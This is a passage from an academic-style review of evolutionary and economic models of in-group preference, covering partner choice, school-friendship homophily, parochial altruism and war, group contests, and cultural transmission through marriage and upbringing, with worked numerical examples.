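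The models also treat all partners with the same mark as equally good, so they leave out any protection from cheats that keeping to one's own group might offer. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, study the donation game among people who interact only with others who share their mark. With an average of one mutation in behaviour and one in marks per generation, selection favours cooperation when the benefit is more than 11 times the cost with two marks, but only 4.3 times with ten. More marks divide the population into more separate groups, where cooperators are more likely to meet each other. But the model assumes that everyone keeps to their own mark, so the result does not show that an individual would gain by doing so.

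### Two types that prefer each other

Selection can also maintain a preference for people unlike oneself. Wang and Wu give an example in which "own kind" means preference type and everyone can see everyone else's type. The game is the same prisoner's dilemma they used when types were hidden. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 3 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1.

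The population is split equally between two types. People care about their partner's payoff as much as their own if the partner is of the other type, and are selfish with everyone else. A mixed pair cooperates because both partners care about the pair's total payoff, which defecting would reduce from 8 to 6. Two people of the same type both defect. Everyone therefore seeks out the other type, and in the stable matching all pairs are mixed and everyone earns 4.

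Newcomers of a third type cannot attract partners from these pairs. Everyone in a mixed pair has a utility of 8, while a resident paired with a newcomer would be selfish and get at most 5. The newcomers therefore have to pair with each other. No pair can earn more than 8 in total, so newcomers can at best average 4 each, the same as the residents.

An increase in one of the two existing types corrects itself. If one type grows to 50.5% of the population, its surplus members have nobody of the other type left to pair with, so they pair with each other, defect and earn 3. Their type's average falls to about 3.98, while the other type still earns 4. If one type grew to 90%, it would average only about 3.11, so the rarer type would recover quickly.

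Two people of the same type could also earn 8 together if they cooperated, but their preferences prevent it, so the advantage of mixed pairs does not come from complementary skills. These people would treat a newcomer as selfishly as they treat their own type, so they are not tolerant in general. The example shows that when people can choose their partners, an outward-looking preference can be as secure against small invasions as an inward-looking one, if it leads to efficient pairs and the two types are equally common.

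### Refusing outsiders to protect one's standing

People may refuse good outside partners because of how others would react. In *Spontaneous Discrimination* (2013), Marcin Pęski and Balázs Szentes model people who repeatedly meet potential partners and decide whether to form profitable partnerships with them. Everyone has a physical colour and a social colour. The social colour is like a reputation, carrying information about the physical colours of a person's past partners. Neither colour affects what a partnership earns, but people see both before they decide. In some environments there are equilibria in which people turn down profitable partners because of these colours, since accepting an outsider would damage their standing with those they meet later.

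Damage to one's standing can be added to the earlier calculation. If accepting an outsider leads to later losses worth *L*, refusal pays when

*L* > *g* + *k*/*s*.

Suppose a minority member could gain 2 by dealing with an outsider and would also avoid a wait that would reduce their payoff by 1. Later losses from being shunned by insiders must then exceed 3 to deter the deal. If each insider who shuns this person takes away a deal worth 1, four refusals are enough.

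Insiders who shun someone also give up profitable deals, so they need a reason to keep shunning. One possible reason is that dealing with someone who has a bad reputation would damage their own. Without some such reason, each insider would do better to ignore the person's history, and the threat of shunning would not be credible.

No one in such a society needs to like their own group or dislike the other. People with a parochial preference and people with none refuse the same partners and earn the same, so selection favours neither. The preference can therefore survive as long as the convention does. If later partners stopped caring about a person's past, people who had refused outsiders only to protect their standing would begin to accept them. Those with a parochial preference would keep refusing outsiders and begin to earn less than those who accept them.

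### Segregation among tolerant people

A concern for the feelings of intolerant people could also keep tolerant people apart. *Evolutionarily stable networks* (Bayer, 2023), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models how people form links when they meet others with the same inherited strategy more often than chance, to a degree *r*. As in other models with assortative meetings, evolution favours a kind of altruism, in which people behave as if they gave weight *r* to every gain or loss their actions bring to others in their interaction group, such as a village, school class or office.

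In one application, the interaction group contains two clans. A link between two people gives each a benefit *w*, which varies from pair to pair, and costs each *c*. Some people are radicals, who lose *φ* from every link between the clans, including links between other people. The rest are moderates, who don't have this loss.

If everyone cared only about their own payoff, two moderates from different clans would form a link whenever *w* > *c*, just as they would within a clan. As radicals became a smaller share of the population, segregation would disappear. But moderates with the evolved altruism take some account of the radicals' losses. If there are *R* radicals, two moderates from different clans form a link only when

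*w* > *c* + *rφR*/2.

The extra term depends on the number of radicals, not their share. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *φ* is 1. In a group of 100 people with 10 radicals, a link between moderates of different clans must be worth 1 more than a link within a clan. In a group of 10,000 with 100 radicals, it must be worth 10 more, although their share has fallen from 10% to 1%. Bayer proves that if the number of radicals grows without limit while their share falls to zero, homophily approaches its maximum and practically all links are within clans.

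This conclusion depends heavily on two things staying the same as the group grows. Each radical must suffer as much from a link between two strangers among 10,000 people as from one between two neighbours among 100, and the altruism must remain equally strong. If *r* fell in proportion to group size, to 0.002 in the larger group, the extra benefit required would be only 0.1. Bayer justifies a constant *r* by assuming that modern groups have grown too quickly for evolved behaviour to adapt, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. The model is more convincing for a village where everybody knows who associates with whom than for a large city.

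Even where the assumptions hold, the moderates' behaviour is no evidence of their attitude to the other clan, because they would gladly form more links if the radicals stopped minding.

### Preference and opportunity in school friendships

In *An Economic Model of Friendship*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007) tried to separate preference from opportunity using data from 84 American high schools. Researchers had shown students a list of their schoolmates and asked them to name up to five friends of each sex. In one school, 51% of students were white and 38% were Black, but about 85% of each group's friendships were with students of the same race.

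Group size affects these figures even when nobody has a preference. If friendships formed at random, a group with 90% of the students would have 90% of its friendships within the group. Currarini and colleagues therefore use an index that the sociologist James Coleman introduced in 1958. If *w* is a group's share of the school and *H* is the share of its friendships within the group, the index is (*H* − *w*)/(1 − *w*). It is 0 if the group's friendships reflect the school's composition and 1 if they are all within the group.

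The same three economists fitted curves to these data in a second paper, *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (2009). The curves imply the following averages.

| Group's share of the school | Friends per student | Friendships within the group | Coleman's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 30% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 63% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 76% | 0.52 |
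| 70% | 7.2 | 82% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 91% | 0.06 |

Members of larger groups have more friends on average, and friendships are most biased towards one's own group in mid-sized groups. A group's share of the school accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the number of friends, but 73% of the variation in the index of own-group bias.

#### How the model separates the two

In the model, students meet each other one at a time and befriend everyone they meet. Each meeting takes time and effort, and each new friend adds less satisfaction than the last, so students eventually stop looking. Students may value a friend from another group less than one from their own.

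If students do not care which group a friend belongs to, they all stop searching at the same point and have the same number of friends, however biased their meetings are. In the model, therefore, preference explains why members of larger groups have more friends. Students who prefer their own group find searching more rewarding when that group is large, because they meet its members more often, and so they search for longer. But preference alone cannot bias every group's friendships towards its own members. When students meet in proportion to the number in each group looking for friends, one group can have a surplus of friendships among its members only if another has a shortage. In the model, the general bias comes from meetings, which may be more frequent within a group because its members share classes and clubs or because students meet friends of friends.

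An example from the first paper shows the effect of preference when meetings are unbiased. Two thirds of the students belong to one group, and everyone values a friend from the other group half as much as one from their own. Majority students search longer than minority students and make about 37% more friends. Because they also make up a larger share of those still searching than of the school, 73% of their friendships are within the group. Only 27% of minority students' friendships are within their own group, although they make up a third of the school. An observer who looked only at these friendships might conclude that minority students prefer outsiders, even though they prefer their own group as strongly as the majority does.

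#### What the estimates show

The second paper estimates both kinds of bias for each racial group.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a friend of another race, if one of the same race is worth 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Bias in meetings (1 means none) | 7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

By these estimates, white students have the strongest preference for their own race but meet others without bias, while Black students have one of the weakest preferences and the most biased meetings. The two groups can therefore have equally segregated friendships for different reasons. Friendships are more segregated in schools with more than 1,000 students, which Currarini and colleagues attribute mainly to meetings, with preferences changing little. They suggest that a small group may find it easier to sustain its own clubs and activities in a large school.

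The separation depends on the model, and Currarini and colleagues warn that the estimates may reflect factors it omits, such as social and economic differences associated with race. The estimate of 1 for white students is also the lowest the method allows, and very small groups with erratic friendships may have influenced it. The link between group size and number of friends, which is used to estimate preference, varies by race. White students have more friends where their group is larger, Hispanic students have fewer, and there is no clear trend for Black or Asian students. Members of larger groups could also have more friends because they meet more people in the same amount of time, even if they have no preference for their own group.

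"Opportunity" may also partly reflect earlier choices. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed interactions in a large university community. Very similar people were more likely than average to form new ties. But new ties formed mostly among people who already had a friend or an activity in common, which limited whom anyone could choose. Preference and proximity had helped determine who became a friend of a friend. A student who joins a club to be with people of the same background, and then befriends whoever is there, would appear in the school model to have biased meetings and no preference for their own group.

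Sorting can happen quickly. In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and colleagues (2026) studied two cohorts of new college students. Within one term, the students had segregated themselves on two thirds of 16 traits, and their networks changed little afterwards. This speed suggests that similarity matters from the first choice of friends, but it does not show whether students valued similarity for its own sake or expected to get on more easily with similar people.

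Fu and colleagues estimated people's preference for similar partners from who associates with whom. Their estimates range from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the trait and the population, where 0.5 means no preference. They assumed that people meet at random and that observed ties are successful matches. If people meet members of their own group more often than they would at random, the same ties imply a weaker preference.

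In the school model, a school split evenly between two groups can be fully mixed even if all students strongly prefer their own group, because students who meet at random befriend whomever they meet. The same school can be highly segregated without that preference if students mostly meet their own group. We therefore cannot tell from segregation in matching alone whether people have a parochial preference.

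## Conflict between groups

People who turn outsiders away give up whatever those outsiders would have brought. People who attack outsiders also give this up and may die in the fighting, but if they win, they can take the losers' land, which they could not do just by refusing to trade. "Own kind" here means the group in which a person lives or fights, regardless of what its other members want.

The best-known model of this trade-off comes from the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), they define altruism as benefiting fellow group members in ways that leave oneself worse off, and parochialism as hostility towards members of other groups. They call the combination parochial altruism.

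Altruism and parochialism are each a handicap on their own. Altruists give something up to benefit their whole group, so members who give up nothing do better. Parochial people miss out on trade, alliances and mutual insurance with other groups. Neither trait alone helps a group win wars either, because hostile people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives for the group, and altruists who aren't hostile don't provoke wars.

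### The simulation

The simulation contains 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. Counting children and old people, each group would have about 78 people, roughly the size of three forager bands. Each member inherits the two traits separately, so there are four types.

| Type | Contributes to the group | Gains from peaceful dealings with other groups | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
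| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02, which the group shares equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so each contribution leaves the altruist about 0.009 worse off.

In every generation, each group also meets another. The probability that the meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant people in one group times the share in the other. If it is peaceful, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in total, and parochial people gain nothing.

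A hostile meeting does not always lead to war. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, which Choi and Bowles published with the article, gives the probability of war as the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, so groups with equal shares do not fight. If each group has 26 members, with 18 parochial altruists in one and 13 in the other, war follows 19% of hostile meetings. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars, and the rest end in a draw.

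Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying, even in a draw. If the weaker group loses, each of its remaining members dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in fighters, or 48% in this example. Once the difference reaches 40 percentage points, nobody in the losing group survives. Children of randomly chosen couples from the winning group replace the dead on both sides.

After the public goods game, people reproduce within their group in proportion to their payoffs. A child gets each trait from either parent with equal probability, so the two traits have no tendency to stay together. A quarter of each group then joins a common pool of migrants, who resettle at random. Group size is fixed, so a generous group can grow, and altruism can spread, only through conquest.

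### What tolerance earns

An individual always does better by being tolerant in a peaceful meeting. The overall gain from tolerance depends on how many other people are tolerant, as the following figures show. The last column, which is an illustration and not part of the simulation, gives the gain if tolerant people could deal with each other even when their groups were hostile.

| Tolerant share of both groups | Chance of a peaceful meeting | Tolerant person's expected gain | Expected gain if individuals could deal separately |
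|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 0.0190 | 0.0234 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.0033 | 0.0130 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.0002 | 0.0052 |

When 90% of people are tolerant, a parochial person gives up about twice as much as an altruist does, so parochialism can spread only if gains from war make up for this large loss. When 20% are tolerant, a parochial person gives up almost nothing, because parochial people have already ruined exchange for everyone. Similarly, in the search for business partners, a lone open-minded person gained nothing once both groups refused each other.

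The last column matters most for parochial preferences when people can choose partners across groups. In the simulation, whole groups meet, and tolerant people cannot trade separately with tolerant outsiders. If they could, the gain from tolerance would be 25 times as large in a population where 20% were tolerant, and war would have to make up for a correspondingly larger loss to parochial people.

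### Trading and fighting regimes

Each simulation run starts with only tolerant non-altruists and lasts 50,000 generations. The population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the first, about 15% of people are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and 4% are both. In this state, 24% of meetings are hostile. In the second, about 85% of people have each trait, two thirds are parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings are hostile.

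Changes between peace and war are rare but abrupt. Random differences in who mates, migrates and meets whom can push the population past a tipping point, after which it can go from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

In a commentary quoted by Bownds (2007), Holly Arrow describes these states as regimes of selfish traders and generous warriors. War in only 10 to 20% of encounters can maintain high levels of parochial altruism, partly because hostile meetings that end in a standoff also prevent trade and so remove the reward for tolerance. Wars are most common when 40 to 70% of people are parochial altruists. Above that range, more groups are evenly matched and avoid each other.

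The way groups meet in the model directs benefits toward people of the same type, even though nobody looks for similar partners. Peaceful exchange takes place mainly between groups with many tolerant members, so tolerant people benefit each other. Parochial altruists mostly fight groups with fewer fighters than their own. The rewards of victory therefore go disproportionately to other parochial altruists, which makes up for the deaths among them.

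### Migration, group size and gains from trade

War favours parochial altruists only if groups differ in their share of them. Under the published rules, a hostile meeting kills 28% of the weaker group's non-fighters on average when the shares differ by 40 percentage points, but 6% when they differ by 20. Halving the difference cuts the deaths by almost four fifths because war becomes less likely, the stronger group is less certain to win, and defeat kills fewer of the losers.

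Migration reduces these differences. If a group has 80% parochial altruists in a population that averages 40%, one round of migration at the standard rate lowers the group's share to 70%, and a second lowers it to about 63%. Larger groups also differ less by chance. If half the population has a trait, random inheritance typically makes a group of 26 deviate from the average by about 10 percentage points, and a group of 104 by about 5. Choi and Bowles accordingly found fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths when they raised the migration rate or the group size.

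Heavier losses among the defeated had the opposite effect. As mortality among fighters rose, the share of deaths due to war first increased, then fell, because few parochial altruists were left to start wars. Parochial altruism did better still in a variant where the victorious fighters killed fewer of the losers and had children with the survivors, because then only fighters gained from repopulating the conquered site.

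Larger gains from exchange would put parochial people at a greater disadvantage, but mainly where peace already prevails. If the gain from each tolerant outsider doubled, a tolerant person's expected gain would rise by 0.019 in a population that was 90% tolerant, and by 0.0002 in one that was 20% tolerant. Trade would therefore do more to prevent a slide into war than to end a warlike regime. Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham (2020) are more optimistic. In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, they argue that peaceful relations can emerge when economic conditions let both groups gain from dealing with each other, where before one could gain only what the other lost. In the simulation, people in a warlike regime would also need a way to reach willing partners before they could benefit.

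### Selection at two levels

In the simulation, selection within groups works against parochial altruists, but selection between groups can favour them. García and van den Bergh also studied parochial altruism as a product of selection at both levels in *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection* (2011).

An example shows how selection within groups and selection between groups combine. Suppose two groups are the same size, one with 80% fighters and the other with 20%, and fighters have 10% fewer children than other members of their group. Without conquest, the share of fighters in the whole population falls from 50% to 48.3%. If the first group takes a quarter of the second group's land and fills it with its own children, the share rises to 55.8%. But if the groups begin with 55% and 45% fighters, the share falls to 48.6% even with the same conquest.

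Competition between groups also changes the value of kindness to outsiders, because it strengthens a rival, while kindness to insiders makes their group more likely to expand. Hostility to outsiders causes the conflict itself. Choi and Bowles point out that earlier models of multilevel selection assumed conflict between groups, whereas in their model the amount of war depends on how many people are parochial.

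### Contests without group selection

Favouritism in conflict can evolve without groups replacing each other. *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2012) models a population of 2*n* people divided at random into two groups of *n*. Each person chooses how much effort to put into a contest, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each member of the winning group receives a prize *Q*, and everyone in both groups loses the value of their own effort.

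Selfish people would each put in *Q*/(4*n*). The evolutionarily stable effort is slightly higher, *Q*/(4*n* − 2), because the population is finite and success is relative. Extra effort raises the expected prize of *n* − 1 fellow group members and lowers that of *n* outsiders by the same amount each. Because outsiders outnumber fellow group members by one, extra effort slightly harms everyone else on average, and the person making it gains relative to them.

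With two people in each group and a prize of 24, selfish people would put in 3 each, but the stable effort is 4. When everyone puts in 4, they earn 8 on average. A newcomer who puts in 3 earns more, 8.2, but the others now average about 8.27 because both opponents gain 0.8, which outweighs the loss to the newcomer's partner. Since the newcomer earns less than the others' average, the lower effort does not spread.

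Konrad and Morath then ask which preferences would produce the stable effort. A person in their model adds *a* times the payoff of each fellow insider to their own, and subtracts *s* times the payoff of each outsider. Neither weight can be negative. The stable combinations satisfy

*a* = 1/[(2*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)] − *sn*/(*n* − 1).

With two people in each group, the weights on altruism (*a*) and spite (*s*) are stable only if *a* + 2*s* equals 1/3. Stable combinations include 1/9 on each, altruism of 1/3 with no spite, and spite of 1/6 with no altruism. The weights shrink quickly as groups grow.

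| Group size | Extra effort compared with selfish people | Weight on insiders if there is no spite | Weight on outsiders if there is no altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 26 | 2% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

These results don't require people to see each other's preferences or groups to last. Each person assumes that everyone else has the same preferences, though Konrad and Morath show that their result does not depend on the newcomer believing this. Their result would also hold if the groups were reshuffled after every contest. Cheikbossian (2021) also derives altruism towards insiders from a contest between groups, in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*.

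But the contest model explains only how hard people fight, not why. Love of insiders and hatred of outsiders can produce the same effort, and when they do, selection favours neither motive over the other. In groups as large as those in Choi and Bowles, the stable preferences are almost indistinguishable from selfishness. The model also doesn't let contestants trade with the other side, so it cannot show that favouritism would survive if they could.

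### How common prehistoric war was

Choi and Bowles designed their simulation to resemble human life in the late Pleistocene and early Holocene, which they date from about 125,000 to 7,000 years ago. Parochial altruism in the model requires less war than they think took place. In the warlike regime, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. The estimate from archaeology and studies of foragers is more than three times as high. Bowles adds, in an essay excerpted by Bownds (2008), that projectile weapons let people kill from a distance, which would have made aggression less dangerous to the attacker.

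In *The controversial origins of war and peace*, Glowacki (2024) reports that some researchers trace war back as far as the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, while others date it mainly to settled life and agriculture. He finds some support for both views. If war is recent, it had far less time to shape inherited preferences, though it could still have shaped customs.

How long peace between groups has existed also matters. *The evolution of peace*, also by Glowacki, puts the preconditions for peace within the past 100,000 years and argues that intermittent violence probably continued alongside it. If earlier groups had few peaceful dealings, they would have lost little trade by being hostile, a small amount of war could have sustained that hostility, and tolerance would have become valuable only later.

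Even an accurate count of war deaths would not settle the question, because selection in the simulation depends on who dies and who replaces them. Raids that killed many people but left every group on its own land would have much less effect than a few conquests. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared care of children and the need to find food together as rival explanations for why people cooperate so much.

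### Whether altruism and hostility need each other

The simulation partly builds in its conclusion that the two traits evolve together, because only people with both traits fight. In the model, nobody can be tolerant in peacetime and still defend the group when others attack. Such people would keep the gains from trade and help deter invaders, and a population with many of them might resist parochial altruists without sharing their hostility.

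A model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman divides the traits differently (summary reproduced in Khan 2008, *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*). It separates belligerence, which makes a man's group more likely to attack, from bravery, which makes the group more likely to win. Each trait then needs its own evolutionary explanation, and neither requires a general kindness to insiders.

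*An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* found no connection between how altruistic and how parochial its participants were. This is weaker evidence against Choi and Bowles than it may appear, because even in the warlike regime of their simulation, knowing that someone is altruistic barely helps predict whether that person is parochial. If 85% of people had each trait and the two were unrelated, about 72% would have both, and the simulation's figure is about two thirds. The two traits depend on each other through their effects on groups.

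### Whether fighters really lose by fighting

*The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), a review, warns that fighters in these models may benefit directly from fighting, and that group members may be closely related. Either would make the fighters' behaviour less puzzling. Choi and Bowles reply that the danger to fighters far outweighs their direct benefits. On relatedness, they reply that groups are quite large, that migration is random, and that mating within groups is random too.

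Under the published rules, the first reply seems to depend on the circumstances. In the earlier example of a group with 13 fighters facing one with 18, a member who does not fight has a 5.5% chance of dying once a hostile meeting begins. If that person becomes a fourteenth fighter, the chance falls to 5.1%, because the groups are more evenly matched, which makes war both less likely and less deadly. In a group that is already stronger, however, only fighters are in danger. Some fighters in weaker groups are therefore protecting themselves as well as their neighbours.

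Conquest can fill a site with children from a single group, so the new neighbours are more closely related than they would be with migration alone. How long this lasts depends on how many people leave.

### Whether migration is too high

Forager groups exchange members through marriage and movement, and Choi and Bowles based their migration rate of 25% per generation on observed hunter-gatherers. In their simulation, parochial altruism survives at that rate in groups of 26, but it is less likely to survive in larger groups or with more migration. The objection from migration is strongest if the traits are genetic, because migrants keep their genes and pass them on to their children.

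Choi and Bowles wrote that there was no evidence for such genes, and that teaching and accidental exposure could readily redirect human parochialism. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report that most scholars now consider the biological interpretation implausible. They regard a cultural interpretation, in which preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, as still open.

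Culture weakens the objection about migration. Newcomers can adopt the customs of the group they join, so groups may remain different even when many people move between them. But culture also makes hostility easier to lose. A child in the simulation can get its attitude to outsiders only from its parents or by rare mutation, while a real child can also learn from teachers, friends and neighbours who trade with the other side.

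## Marriage and upbringing

To try to counteract the influence of teachers, friends and neighbours, parents can talk to their children about their faith, choose their school, and marry someone who will help. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a theory of cultural transmission around these efforts. "Own kind" here means the group, such as a religion, except in a model of attitudes to working wives, where it means preference type. Unlike in most of the earlier models, children can end up in a different group from their parents.

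### Why minorities try harder

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) assumes that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values. A devout mother may know that a secular daughter would be happy, yet she rates that life by how she would feel about living it. Bisin and Verdier call this imperfect empathy, and it makes every parent want a child who shares the parent's trait.

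In the simplest version, each family has one parent and one child, and there are two traits. The parent's teaching succeeds with probability *d*. If it fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult. When a share *q* of the population has the parent's trait, the child therefore acquires it with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*. If the two groups teach with success rates *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first group's share changes at the rate

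d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Children who copy random adults do so in proportion to the existing shares, so only the difference in teaching changes those shares.

Teaching takes time and effort, and it makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other trait, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of people who have the parent's trait. Suppose a parent gains utility *V* from having a child with the same trait instead of the other one, and teaching that succeeds with probability *d* takes effort that lowers utility by *d*²/2. The parent's best choice is *d* = *V*(1 − *q*). With *V* at 0.8, parents in a group of 30% succeed 56% of the time, and parents in the other 70% succeed 24% of the time. Majority parents put in less effort because their children will probably pick up the trait from other people anyway. In the next generation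 the minority grows to about 37%, and it keeps growing until the groups are equal. If one group has a *V* of 0.8 and the other 0.4, the first ends up with two thirds of the population.

Much of this effort is wasted. When the groups are equal, parents in both succeed 40% of the time, and the groups' shares would be the same even if nobody taught. Bisin and Verdier show that both groups would be better off if they both taught less.

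Minority parents do not always try harder to pass on their traits. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case in which teaching works only if the child meets a role model who agrees with the parent. A small group has few such role models, and if both groups care equally about passing on their traits, the one that starts with less than half the population disappears.

### How teaching differs from selection by payoff

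In this model, a trait can persist without bringing any material advantage, because its bearers work hardest to pass it on when it is rare. Material payoff does not appear in the equation. In the models of earlier sections, by contrast, a group whose members refused good outside partners had to make up the loss in some other way.

Suppose one group has three children for every two in the other. If both groups teach equally well whatever their size, the more fertile group takes over completely. If parents adjust their effort as described above and both groups care equally, the more fertile group ends up with only 60% of the population. Fertility then affects each group's size but not whether it survives. However, Bisin and Verdier find that the minority can die out when parents can choose how many children to have but not how hard to teach them. Majority parents then have more children because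 each child is more likely to turn out as they wish.

The theory takes the parents' wish as given, however, so it explains how groups survive better than why people care about them. If members of one group did not care whether their children stayed in it, they would not teach them its ways, and the other group would gradually absorb them. A similar process might occur within a group, though Bisin and Verdier do not model it. If children learned strictness along with the faith, strict families would lose fewer children to the majority than relaxed families, and strictness would probably spread among those who remained.

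### Choosing a spouse who will help

In an earlier article, *Beyond the Melting Pot* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000), children have two parents, and only couples who share a trait can teach it. The children of mixed couples copy a random adult. Bisin and Verdier note that their results require only that same-trait couples teach more effectively than mixed couples. A person who wants children of the same faith therefore has a reason to marry within it, even if they don't prefer the company of fellow believers.

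People can look for a spouse in a restricted pool of their own group, but this takes effort. Those who do not marry there enter a common pool, where couples form at random. If half of a 30% minority and a tenth of the majority marry in their restricted pools, the minority makes up about 19% of the common pool. Across both pools, about 60% of minority members then marry within their group, twice the share under random marriage.

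Minority members have more reason to use a restricted pool, because they would probably marry out in the common one. They have less reason if the majority keeps to its own pool, since minority members then make up a larger share of the common pool. Higher divorce rates also weaken the incentive to use a restricted pool, because a single parent teaches less effectively than a couple who agree.

Bisin and Verdier give two examples of restricted marriage pools. French aristocratic families list themselves in a directory, the Bottin Mondain, which new families can join only by invitation. They also take turns hosting expensive parties where their children meet. In Orthodox Jewish Brooklyn, matchmakers told each family how observant the other was, and kosher pizza parlours and summer camps later took over some of the matchmakers' work.

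### Religious marriages in the United States

*Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2004) fitted a version of this model to survey data from 23 states between 1972 and 1996. Marriage within the faith was far more common than chance would produce. Catholics made up 4% of the sample in Tennessee, yet 66% of them had married Catholics. Parents who shared a faith were also much more likely to pass it on. When both parents were Protestant, 92% of children were too, but with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 51% were Protestant and 31% were Catholic.

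Bisin and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how much parents would mind having a child of another religion. The table gives the estimated loss as a percentage of the value of a child who shares the parent's religion. "Other" includes people with no religion.

| Parent | Protestant child | Catholic child | Jewish child | Other child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | – | 24% | 23% | 6% |
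| Catholic | 29% | – | 3% | 2% |
| Jewish | 95% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Other | 20% | 31% | 0% | – |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that Jewish parents placed almost no value on a child of another religion, while Catholics hardly minded a Jewish child. Some of the figures are very imprecise, including the last figure in the Jewish row's Catholic column and the 0% for other parents with a Jewish child. The method also assumes that finding a spouse and teaching a child are equally difficult for every religion, given its share of the state's population. If Jews had better matchmakers or schools, that advantage would appear in the estimates as a stronger wish for Jewish children.

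The model also treats each state as a single marriage market. If Tennessee's Catholics lived near each other and met at the same parishes, many would have married each other without seeking a Catholic spouse. This makes it hard to separate preference from opportunity, as with school friendships.

There is some independent evidence that children matter to the choice of spouse. Bisin and colleagues found that marriage within the faith was more common among couples who married young or had more than one child. Bisin and Verdier cite a survey from 1987–88 in which 51% of married couples shared a religion, compared with 37% of unmarried couples living together, who typically expected few children. This evidence is only suggestive, because more religious people may also be more likely to marry, marry young and have large families.

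The estimates changed one prediction of the simpler model. While a group is small, its members' efforts increase as it grows, because finding a spouse and teaching are especially hard for a very small group. Efforts fall only as the group approaches a majority. Minorities still tried harder than majorities overall, and in simulations the Jewish population did not shrink as fast as projected from intermarriage rates. Its long-run share tended to rise where Catholics were numerous and fall where Protestants dominated.

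### When marriage is random

Marriage can influence which preferences survive even if parents make no special effort to teach them. In *Preference evolution in different matching markets* (Wu and Zhang, 2021), men prefer either a wife who works or one who stays at home, and sons prefer a wife who does what their mother did. Each woman decides whether to work before she marries. Everyone does better with a spouse of the matching type.

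In one of Wu and Zhang's numerical examples, a working woman gets a payoff of 5 if her husband approves and 1 if he does not. A woman who stays at home gets 4 if her husband prefers that and 0 if he does not. Working also has a personal cost, which differs between women and is negative for those who enjoy it. In the example, these costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

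If marriages are random and a share *p* of men approve of working wives, a woman works when her cost is below 8*p* − 3. The more men approve, the more women work, and the more sons approve in the next generation. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where almost no women work and one where almost all do. The tipping point between them is about 31%.

If marriage is assortative, a woman of the rarer type can still find a man who wants her. A shortage of working women makes working more attractive, because each working woman is sure of a husband who approves. In the only stable outcome, women work if their cost is below 5 − 4 = 1, so 84% work and the other 16% marry men who prefer a wife at home.

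Now suppose that a share *λ* of marriages is random and the rest are assortative. In a lasting outcome, the share of women who work must equal the share whose cost is below

*λ*(8*p* − 3) + (1 − *λ*).

Wu and Zhang prove that there is a critical value of *λ* up to which one outcome is stable and above which two are. In this example it is about 0.71. More generally, let Δ be the combined gain that the two types of women get from a matching husband instead of a mismatched one, here 4 + 4 = 8. Let *f* be the height of the cost distribution at its peak, which is greater when women's costs are more alike. There can be two stable outcomes only if

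*λ*Δ*f* > 1.

Here this requires *λ* to be above 0.31. The condition is not sufficient, because one type may be so much more rewarding that the other cannot become the norm unless marriage is even more random.

In this example, assortative marriage preserves a minority preference, while random marriage nearly eliminates whichever preference starts on the wrong side of the tipping point. But Wu and Zhang point out that assortative marriage does not always produce the more balanced outcome. If one type has a large enough advantage, almost everyone adopts it.

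The model also implies that a temporary shock, such as women's work during a world war, can change attitudes permanently only if marriage is sufficiently random. Wu and Zhang measure matching on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (fully assortative). They report 0.24 for the match between American husbands' approval of working wives and whether their own wives work, and 0.54 for the match in India between whether a woman works and whether her family would allow it. The Indian figure is weak evidence about how couples form, because a woman whose family forbids her to work is unlikely to work whomever she married.

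### When some people want to marry out

In these models, everyone prefers to marry within their own group. Hiller, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Marital Preferences and Stable Matching in Cultural Evolution*, instead let some people prefer a spouse from the other group. Couples form by stable matching, as in Gale and Shapley's model. When several matchings are stable, the one best for the proposing sex occurs. Couples from the same group can pass on their culture directly, while the children of mixed couples copy a random adult of their own sex.

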